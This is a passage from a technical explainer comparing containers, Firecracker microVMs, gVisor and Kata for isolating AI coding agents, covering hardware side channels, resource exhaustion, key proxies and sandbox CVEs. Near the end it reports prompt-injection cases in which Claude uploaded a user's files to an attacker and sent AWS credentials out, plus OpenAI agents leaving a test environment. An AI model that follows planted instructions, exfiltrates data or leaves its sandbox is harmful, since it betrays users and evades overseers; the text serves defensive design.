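| Kernel page-table isolation on | It keeps most kernel memory out of the page tables used by ordinary programs, which stops the Meltdown attack | Yes |
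| Spectre mitigations on | They limit how far one program can influence the processor's guesses about another | Yes |
| L1 Terminal Fault mitigation on | The host clears the core's first-level cache before entering a guest | Not the clearing; the kernel protects against ordinary processes in another way |
| Memory with protection against Rowhammer | Rapid, repeated access to some memory cells can change bits in neighbouring ones | Yes |

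Agache and colleagues advise against sharing files, but sharing can save memory in both systems. Containers share cached image files, and microVMs cloned from one snapshot share memory pages. A reasonable compromise is to share only among sandboxes that belong to the same customer.

Several of the processor measures also need updated microcode, the processor's internal software, which the host's owner has to install because a guest can't.

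Turning off hyper-threading can reduce a processor's computing power by up to 30%, according to a 2002 estimate that Weissman and colleagues cite. Flatcar, a Linux distribution for container hosts, leaves it on by default for compatibility, although the project warns that software can't fully mitigate MDS or L1 Terminal Fault on affected Intel processors while hyper-threading is on. AWS turns it off for Lambda.

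An operator can instead give each customer whole cores, including both threads of each core. This is impractical for functions that run for a fraction of a second, but easier for coding agents that run for hours. It wastes capacity when an agent is idle, and it doesn't separate caches that several cores share.

### What still leaked in 2023

Weissman and colleagues tested whether Firecracker's recommended settings were enough to stop Spectre and several kinds of MDS attack, including one called Medusa. They ran published demonstration programs on a server with an Intel Skylake 4114 processor, using Firecracker 1.0.0 and 1.4.0, and found no difference between the two versions.

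With the kernel's protections off, four of the six tested combinations of Medusa attack and victim program leaked data between ordinary processes on the host, and five leaked data between microVMs. The extra layer of isolation probably caused the additional leak through the way a virtual machine translates memory addresses.

| Protection against the five Medusa leaks between microVMs | Leaks stopped |
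|---|---|
| Hyper-threading off | 1 |
| Guest kernel clears the processor's buffers | 1 |
| Host kernel clears the processor's buffers | 4 |
| Hyper-threading off and host kernel clears the buffers | 5 |

AWS's advice at the time didn't explicitly mention clearing the buffers. Most Linux distributions clear them by default, so many operators had this protection without knowing they needed it.

Spectre was harder to stop, and some variants leaked data even under the recommended settings. Weissman and colleagues found that variants exploiting the processor's prediction of conditional branches still worked with hyper-threading off, as long as the attacker and victim took turns on the same core.

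The experiments show that data could leak between microVMs, but not that an attacker could easily steal a real customer's key. The Medusa victims were prepared programs that repeatedly handled a known secret. The researchers also kept older microcode because a newer version would have disabled a processor feature that some attacks needed. AWS said additional measures protected its own services. It agreed that Firecracker protects against such attacks only in combination with microcode updates and secure host and guest systems, and planned to update its advice.

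### Leaks from guest to host since 2025

Two attacks disclosed in 2025 came closer to real conditions. The researchers published both papers at the same security conference in 2026.

VMScape (CVE-2025-40300) is a Spectre attack from a guest on the VMM that runs it. *VMScape* (Graf, Rüegge and colleagues, 2026) shows that processors don't fully separate branch predictions for a guest from those for the host. According to Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI*, the attack affects AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 and Intel's Coffee Lake, and reads a QEMU process's memory at 32 bytes per second. Linux Journal's *VMScape* reports that it worked against KVM and QEMU in their default configuration.

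At that rate, an attacker could read only about 34 KB in 18 minutes. But OODA Loop's *VMScape* reports that the researchers extracted a disk encryption key in about that time, so a slow leak is enough if the attacker can find the few bytes they need.

The patched host kernel makes the processor discard its stored branch predictions after a VM exit, before control returns to the VMM, which typically reduces performance by about 1%. Intel's *VMSCAPE* (2025) describes the target as host programs such as QEMU. The published demonstration was against QEMU, but Firecracker is also such a program, so its operators should install the fix. Each Firecracker process serves only one microVM, which should limit what an attacker could find in its memory.

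The other attack revives L1 Terminal Fault, which researchers discovered in January 2018. On affected Intel processors, a guest can put a host memory address into its own page tables and mark the entry as absent. The processor may then speculatively use that address, skipping the second layer of translation in KVM's tables. This works only for data already in the core's first-level cache.

In *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues got the data they wanted into that cache by using "half-Spectre" code in the host kernel. This code speculatively loads data from an address the attacker can influence, but doesn't leak the data by itself. VUSec, their research group in Amsterdam, says such code is still very common because developers didn't consider it dangerous.

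On Google's cloud, the attack in *Rain* (2026) revealed which other customers were on the same machine and which programs they were running. It also leaked the encryption key of a web server in another virtual machine. The whole attack took an average of 15 hours under noisy conditions, according to the paper's abstract. On AWS, it exposed only non-sensitive host data, according to SC Media's *Public clouds threatened by old vulnerabilities*.

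The attack works only on older Intel processors, and microcode can't repair the flaw. An operator who has one should be able to block the attack by turning hyper-threading off and clearing the first-level cache each time the processor enters a guest, as Firecracker's guide already recommends. A customer renting a virtual server can't change either setting on the physical machine and has to rely on the provider.

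### When an agent uses too much

A badly written test can start copies of itself without end, and a build can write logs until the disk is full. Docker and Firecracker differ in what happens if the operator hasn't prepared for this:

| Resource | Docker container | Firecracker microVM |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | No limit unless the operator sets one in the cgroup | The guest's configured memory, plus what the host uses on its behalf |
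| Processor time | No limit unless the operator sets one in the cgroup | At most one host processor per virtual processor, plus the VMM's own work |
| Number of processes | No limit unless the operator sets one in the cgroup | Whatever the guest kernel can manage |
| Disk space | Usually whatever is free on the host's disk | The size of the virtual disk |
| Disk and network speed | Optional limits for disks; network limits need other Linux tools | Optional limits for each device |

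A microVM is safer against resource exhaustion by default because the operator has to set its size. If a script in the guest keeps starting copies of itself, the guest runs out of memory and its kernel kills some of the guest's processes. A container with suitable cgroup limits also confines the accident, and its limits are easier to change while the agent is working.

Giving each microVM a fixed size doesn't protect the other agents if the operator has allocated the microVMs more resources in total than the host has. A cgroup limit on the Firecracker process caps the combined processor time of the guest and the VMM.

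### How a token bucket limits a disk

Firecracker applies its disk and network limits in software, as *The Computer System Trail* (2026), a summary of systems research, points out. Each limit is a token bucket, which holds tokens up to a fixed number and refills at a constant rate. Each request uses up tokens, and if there aren't enough left, the request waits. Over any period of *t* seconds, therefore:

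allowance ≤ burst + rate × *t*

The burst is the number of tokens in a full bucket. If a disk's bucket holds 100 MiB and refills at 20 MiB per second, the agent can transfer at most 100 + 20 × 10 = 300 MiB in ten seconds. It can unpack a small archive at full speed, but a long copy soon slows to 20 MiB per second. Over an hour the limit is about 70 GiB, so a bucket limits transfer speed much better than total volume.

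The separate limit on operations matters for small requests. Under a limit of 1,000 operations per second, an agent that writes 4 KiB at a time can write only about 4 MiB per second, even if the byte limit is much higher.

Each of these limits applies to a single device. A hundred agents limited to 20 MiB per second each can still demand 2,000 MiB per second together, which may be more than the host's disk can provide. The operator has to consider the total when setting the rates.

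Firecracker sends the guest's serial console output to its own output on the host. If the operator saves that output in a log file, a guest could fill the host's disk unless the operator caps the file's size or uses the console limit in recent Firecracker versions.

### Work that the guest passes to the host

A guest that stays within its own memory and processors can still make the host do work on its behalf. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Attacks are Forwarded*, studied this in two systems that run containers inside microVMs, Kata Containers 2.4.0-alpha0 with QEMU and firecracker-containerd 1.6.3 with Firecracker 1.1.0. They tested on a small local computer and on physical servers rented from AWS and Alibaba for their sole use, so the results don't directly describe Lambda.

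Three of their attacks on the Firecracker system exhausted something on the host:

| What the guest overloads | Effect on a neighbour | Status in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The host's memory for data waiting to go to disk | Disk writes 70.0% slower with two attackers on AWS, 92.9% slower with ten | Patch pending |
| The host's table of network connections | About half of its packets lost with ten attackers on AWS | Patched |
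| KVM's imitation of an old timer chip | Processor test 75.0% slower with ten attackers, 3.3% slower with one | Patch pending |

In the disk attack, the guests write data faster than the host's disk can, and the unwritten data collects in the host's memory. Once it reaches a threshold, which was 20% of memory on the AWS server (about 38 GB of 192 GB), the kernel makes every program wait for the disk, even programs that have written little. Two attackers, each held to the limit of 20 MiB per second from the example above, would need about a quarter of an hour to produce that much data, and a disk that can write 40 MiB per second would keep up with them.

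The network attack fills the table in which the host records connections for address translation. The attackers did this within a minute by opening many short connections to each other. A limit on bytes does little to prevent this because a new connection needs hardly any data. If the host keeps each entry for two minutes, a guest that opens 1,000 connections per second takes up 120,000 entries. A limit on packets helps, as does a firewall rule that caps the number of connections from each sandbox.

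The timer attack is specific to virtual machines. A guest can set its emulated timer to go off so often that the host kernel spends much of its time delivering the timer's signals. The kernel threads that deliver them run outside the microVM's cgroup, so the cgroup's processor limit doesn't apply. Xiao and colleagues recommend moving these threads into the cgroup or turning the emulated timer off.

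Docker also has the disk and network problems. Containers write to the same host memory and, on a bridge network, use the same connection table, without Firecracker's limiters. A container without access to `/dev/kvm` can't use the timer attack.

In *Enjoy the Free Lunch, Someone Paid for Us*, presented in August 2026, Wang, Luo and colleagues found ways for containers in Kata and Firecracker microVMs to use memory and disk space that the host didn't count against them. Two of the methods use memory that holds file contents, and another writes to file paths that nobody monitors. In the researchers' billing model, an attacker on Firecracker paid about 42% of the normal price. Neighbours lost up to 57.1% of their memory bandwidth and up to 67.06% of their disk throughput. An operator who decides how many agents fit on a machine by adding up their configured sizes should therefore also monitor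 the host's remaining memory and disk space.

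## How agent platforms use the two, and what they must add

Companies that run coding agents for customers often combine the two by packaging the agent's software as a Docker image and running it in a microVM. This is possible because an image contains only files and a few settings. The isolation boundary depends on the program that runs the image and, as Vercel's *MicroVMs vs. containers for running AI-generated code* explains, not on the image itself.

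### A Docker image with its own kernel

Firecracker accepts a kernel file and a disk image, but not a Docker image. So a platform has to unpack the Docker image's layers onto a virtual disk, add a guest kernel and start the program the image specifies. Developers notice little of this work. On Vercel Sandbox, a hosted service for running AI-written code, they can list their tools in a Dockerfile, store the built image in Vercel's registry and boot sandboxes from it. Docker now uses the same image format for Kits, which bundle an agent with its tools and access rules, according to Help Net Security's *Docker introduces OCI-based Kits to package agents and their guardrails*.

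An image that many sandboxes share should contain tools but no data. If a platform saves the disk after one customer's job and starts another customer's job from it, the second customer gets the first customer's files, whether the jobs run in Docker or Firecracker.

Leaving keys in an image that someone may publish is even more dangerous. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes an experiment in which two researchers at Stony Brook University published 300 images containing decoy keys. In the first hundred, bots used more than half of the AWS keys within a minute and all of them within 15 minutes. The bots downloaded the layers most likely to contain keys and searched the files. They hardly ever started the images, so no sandbox could have helped.

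### Agents that start containers

An agent working on a web application may need to run tests against a database that the project supplies as a Docker image, which requires a Docker daemon. If the agent runs in a container, this usually means mounting the host's Docker socket or starting the container with `--privileged`, and either undoes most of the container's protection.

In a microVM, the agent can have its own daemon:

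1. The agent types `docker run`, and the request goes to a daemon that runs as root in the guest.
2. The guest's copy of runc asks the guest kernel for namespaces, a cgroup and a root directory.
3. The guest kernel starts the database as one of its own processes and connects it to a bridge inside the guest.

The daemon still needs permission to mount file systems and change firewall rules, but only in the guest. On the host, the virtual machine is still just one VMM process with its ordinary permissions. This is a stronger reason to choose a virtual machine for a coding agent than for most server programs, which don't start containers.

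The containers in the guest share the guest kernel. If hostile code breaks out of the database container, it can reach the agent's files and the other test services. Vercel suggests separate microVMs for services that need a kernel boundary between them.

Docker uses this argument to sell Docker Sandboxes. In TechTarget's *NanoClaw AI agents find a home in Docker Sandboxes*, Docker's president, Mark Cavage, says that "agents break the container model" because developers normally leave an image unchanged after building it, while an agent starts by installing packages and launching databases. NanoClaw, an agent system that already ran its agents in containers, now runs those containers inside Docker's microVMs.

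Each Docker sandbox has a private daemon and doesn't share images with the others, so ten agents that each download a 2 GB image need 20 GB of disk space. The effect on speed is less clear. Docker's guest post *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026) reports that the same website took about 105 seconds to build on the host and 89 seconds in a sandbox, and concludes that the microVM adds essentially nothing to build time. But the test ran on a Mac, where ordinary Docker containers normally run in a Linux virtual machine too. It therefore probably compared two virtual machines, and is weak evidence of how a microVM affects speed on a Linux server.

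### What the platforms run on

Docker considered Firecracker for Docker Sandboxes but wrote its own VMM, because Firecracker doesn't run natively on macOS or Windows. Docker's VMM uses each system's own hypervisor: Hypervisor.framework on macOS, the Windows Hypervisor Platform on Windows and KVM on Linux. Firecracker's start-up time and memory figures don't apply to Docker's VMM, and neither does the scrutiny Firecracker has had since 2018.

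In April 2026, Docker justified this design by saying that coding agents run on laptops, not in the cloud. Five months later it launched Docker Cloud Sandboxes, which let agents keep running on Docker's servers after the developer closes the laptop. Help Net Security reports that the cloud sandboxes use the same microVM isolation as the local product.

Vercel Sandbox runs on Linux servers, so it can use Firecracker. E2B can too, and the guest author at Docker describes it as a managed service with Firecracker-based sandboxes. By default, Vercel Sandbox allows all outgoing connections and keeps files between sessions. Developers who want it to block connections and discard files after each session have to request both.

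Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, chose a different boundary for each of three products. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives the reasons:

| Product | Boundary | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, when it runs code | A gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, which lasts for one session | To protect Anthropic's servers, and customers from each other |
| Claude Code | Seatbelt on macOS or bubblewrap on Linux, which restrict processes on the developer's own system | Developers need the agent to work with their files and tools, and can judge shell commands |
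| Claude Cowork, for office work | A virtual machine on the user's computer | Most users can't judge whether a shell command is safe |

On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox uses namespaces, so the agent shares the host kernel as it would in Docker. The agent can write only to the project folder and has no network access by default. Anthropic introduced the sandbox after finding that users approved about 93% of permission requests, and says it reduced these requests by 84%.

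Anthropic considered who would use each product and what the agent could damage, and didn't put every agent behind the strongest boundary it had. For claude.ai, where many customers share its servers, it relies on gVisor rather than a microVM.

Cowork also shows the problems a virtual machine can cause. At first the whole agent ran inside it, so if the virtual machine failed to start, the agent couldn't respond to the user. Anthropic moved the part that communicates with the model onto the host and left code execution in the guest. Companies also complained that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, so administrators have to collect event logs from Cowork afterwards.

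### gVisor and Kata Containers

gVisor and Kata Containers are options between an ordinary container and a self-built Firecracker platform. In gVisor, a program called the Sentry answers the agent's system calls and never passes one straight through to the host kernel. It has to make some system calls of its own, but gVisor limits these to a small set. Unless the operator turns on host networking, for example, the Sentry can't create sockets on the host. A program inside such a sandbox therefore couldn't have opened the host's encryption sockets, which Copy Fail required.

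The Sentry needs its own version of every kernel feature that a program uses, and gVisor's developers deliberately leave out specialized ones. This matters more for a coding agent, which may install almost anything, than for a service with a fixed set of programs. But gVisor doesn't need virtualization hardware, though it can use it, so it also runs on rented servers without `/dev/kvm`. gVisor leaves more work to the host than a guest kernel does, which saves memory but slows some programs.

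Kata Containers starts a virtual machine but lets the operator manage it with ordinary container tools. This lets a company that already runs containers add a guest kernel without building a new platform. The boundary depends on the VMM underneath, which may be QEMU, a much larger program than Firecracker. According to the guest author at Docker, the agent platform Modal uses gVisor, and Northflank uses Kata.

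### Project files and what comes back

An operator who has chosen a kernel boundary still has to decide which files the agent may change. Docker Sandboxes shares the current directory with write access when a developer starts an agent with `sbx run`. Docker's *Isolation layers* lists project files that programs on the host may later execute, including Git hooks, build files, editor tasks and AI tool settings. Git hooks are easy to miss because they don't appear in `git diff`, the command developers normally use to review changes.

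Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run in Claude Code before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a settings file in a downloaded project ran a command before Claude Code prompted the user to confirm that they trusted the folder.

Docker's clone mode is safer. The microVM gets a read-only view of the project, and the agent works on its own copy. The developer then fetches the agent's changes with Git and can review them before merging. Fetching doesn't copy the agent's Git hooks, but it does copy any build files the agent changed and committed. The agent can still read the whole project folder, including files that Git ignores, such as an `.env` file containing passwords.

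When a host directory is shared with a guest as read-only, the restriction has to be enforced outside the guest. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026) reports that Docker Sandboxes enforced it only inside the guest, so a program there could still write to the host's directory. MITRE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026), the official record, lists versions 0.35.0 to 0.38.0 as affected.

Sandboxes can also affect each other through shared files. Docker Sandboxes has a shared store of "skills", which are instructions and scripts for agents. If one sandbox can write to the store, it can change a script that an agent in another sandbox later uses. Docker gives conflicting accounts of whether the store is read-only by default, so a developer should check.

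### Keys that stay outside

An agent needs a key to call its language model and often a GitHub token. If these are inside the sandbox, hostile code can read them. Daytona's *Security Advisory* (2026) describes such a case on Daytona's sandbox platform. The platform's software kept the customer's key in a process's memory, and its standard image let any user become root without a password. Anyone who could run commands in the sandbox could read the key and impersonate the customer. Daytona fixed the flaw on the day it received the report.

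Docker Sandboxes keeps keys on the host and adds them to requests on the way out. Docker's *Architecture* sets out the steps:

1. The agent prepares a request with a placeholder where the key belongs.
2. The request leaves the microVM and reaches a proxy on the host.
3. The proxy checks whether the network policy permits the destination.
4. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request.
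5. The reply returns through the proxy, and the key stays on the host.

Hostile code can still misuse the key while the sandbox is running, for instance by sending expensive requests. But it can't copy the key for later use elsewhere, as long as the proxy sends the key only to the right service.

A flaw in Docker Sandboxes, CVE-2026-136998, broke that condition. When a developer approved a Kit, Docker recorded the destinations the Kit could contact but didn't check them again on later runs, according to SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026). An attacker who controlled an update to the Kit could direct requests to another server, and the proxy would add the developer's real key to them. The developer got no new prompt, and the logs didn't show that the request contained the key.

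The security company Endor Labs, whose researcher found the flaw, disclosed it in *CVE-2026-136998*. According to PCQuest, the flaw affected 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub, in versions from 0.43.0 until the fix in 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026. The researcher demonstrated it with a test key, and the published findings don't confirm widespread attacks.

The microVM worked correctly. The key was never inside it, so a stronger kernel boundary would not have helped. Users should install the update and review the approvals they gave earlier.

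Keys with narrow permissions limit the damage from any such leak. In the Stony Brook experiment, some of the decoy OpenAI and Anthropic keys had restricted permissions, and nobody used those to run a model.

### What a permitted destination allows

A packet filter or proxy can limit an agent to approved destinations, but an approved destination may allow actions the operator didn't intend. Claude Cowork needed access to Anthropic's servers. In a case that an outside researcher reported to Anthropic, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's Anthropic key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because the server's address was on its approved list.

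Anthropic now treats permitting an address as permitting everything an agent can do there. It added a second proxy, which allows requests to Anthropic only if they contain the virtual machine's own session token. This proxy runs inside the guest because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other. An agent that became root in the guest might be able to bypass it, so it's a weaker control than one on the host.

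The same problem affects any site where users can publish things. An agent allowed to download code from GitHub may also be able to post a developer's passwords there. The default allowlist for Docker Sandboxes includes wildcards such as `*.googleapis.com`, which covers many services that a coding agent doesn't need. Docker advises users to look through the list and delete what they don't use.

Data can also leave through traffic that the list doesn't cover. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) describes how Docker Sandboxes checked web requests but not DNS queries, which look up the address for a name and can also carry data out. The flaw affected versions from 0.13.0 until the fix in 0.33.0, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment through a service that the environment permitted, according to OpenAI's August 2026 incident report.

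Operators can't count on the model to refuse harmful instructions. In an internal test at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included sending AWS credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, the model had little basis for treating them as an attack. A sandbox that withheld the credentials file or blocked the outside address would have prevented the leak in every attempt.

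Tools can also let an agent bypass the boundary. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to other software. Docker Sandboxes and Claude Cowork run local MCP servers on the host, outside the virtual machine. If such a server can run commands or start containers, the agent can use it to do so with the host's permissions.

Anthropic concludes that the weakest layer is usually the one a company builds itself. In its own products, it says, gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors have been dependable, while its custom proxy failed. The three Docker Sandboxes flaws described here fit that pattern, since none was in the hypervisor. But these are only a few cases, and the kernel and KVM flaws of 2026 could give an attacker control of an entire host. An operator therefore has to keep both the isolation boundary and the software around it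 up to date.

### When a plain container is enough

A plain container is a reasonable choice if the operator trusts what runs in it. Vercel, which sells microVMs, gives the example of a data-conversion program that a model drafts and a developer reviews before it runs. Such a program needs no more isolation than the team's other code. The guest author at Docker would also accept a hardened container for an agent if a developer checks every step. That is safe only if the developer actually reads the agent's requests, since users approve them so readily.

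A container can also be enough for an untrusted agent if the whole machine is disposable. Suppose a company rents a virtual server for each job, runs one agent on it in a Docker container and deletes the server afterwards. An agent that escapes from the container gains control of a kernel that no other job uses, and the provider's hypervisor isolates that kernel from other virtual servers, as KVM does for Firecracker's guests. Running the container with `--privileged`, which lets the agent start its own containers, therefore adds little risk.

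This arrangement needs neither `/dev/kvm` nor a platform for managing microVMs, and every Docker tool works as usual. But a rented server takes longer to start than a microVM and usually costs more for a short job. An escape from the container also still matters if the server holds a deployment key, can obtain cloud credentials from the metadata service or runs a second customer's agent, so the server must be kept free of all three.

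### Choosing by threat and setting

The choices below assume that the operator has already limited the agent's files, keys and destinations, which neither boundary does alone.

| Threat | Setting | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Own laptop | Docker container with a copy of the project | A stray deletion can't reach the home directory, and the original project survives |
| Mistake | One organization's servers | Docker container with limits on memory, processor time and processes | Docker sets no limits by default, so one runaway build could slow every other agent |
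| Mistake | Several customers on one host | MicroVM with a fixed size and limits on disk and network speed | A container with limits would contain the accident, but customers may also run hostile code |
| Hostile code | Own laptop | MicroVM, for example Docker Sandboxes in clone mode | The laptop holds personal files and keys, and Firecracker doesn't run natively on macOS or Windows |
| Hostile code | One organization's servers | MicroVM, or a plain container on a disposable server | Either way, a flaw in the kernel that the agent uses exposes only one job |
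| Hostile code | Several customers on one host | Firecracker with the jailer, one microVM per customer; gVisor where KVM is missing | Containers would share a kernel and its page cache, so one customer could alter another's programs |
| Deliberate escape | Own laptop | A rented server instead; otherwise a microVM without shared folders | After a successful escape, everything on the laptop is within reach |
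| Deliberate escape | One organization's servers | MicroVMs on hosts without other work, behind a firewall on another machine | An attacker who takes over the host still can't change the firewall's rules |
| Deliberate escape | Several customers on one host | Firecracker with the jailer, nesting off and fast host updates; separate hosts for the most sensitive customers | Flaws crossed the KVM boundary in 2026, and side channels can leak data without an escape |
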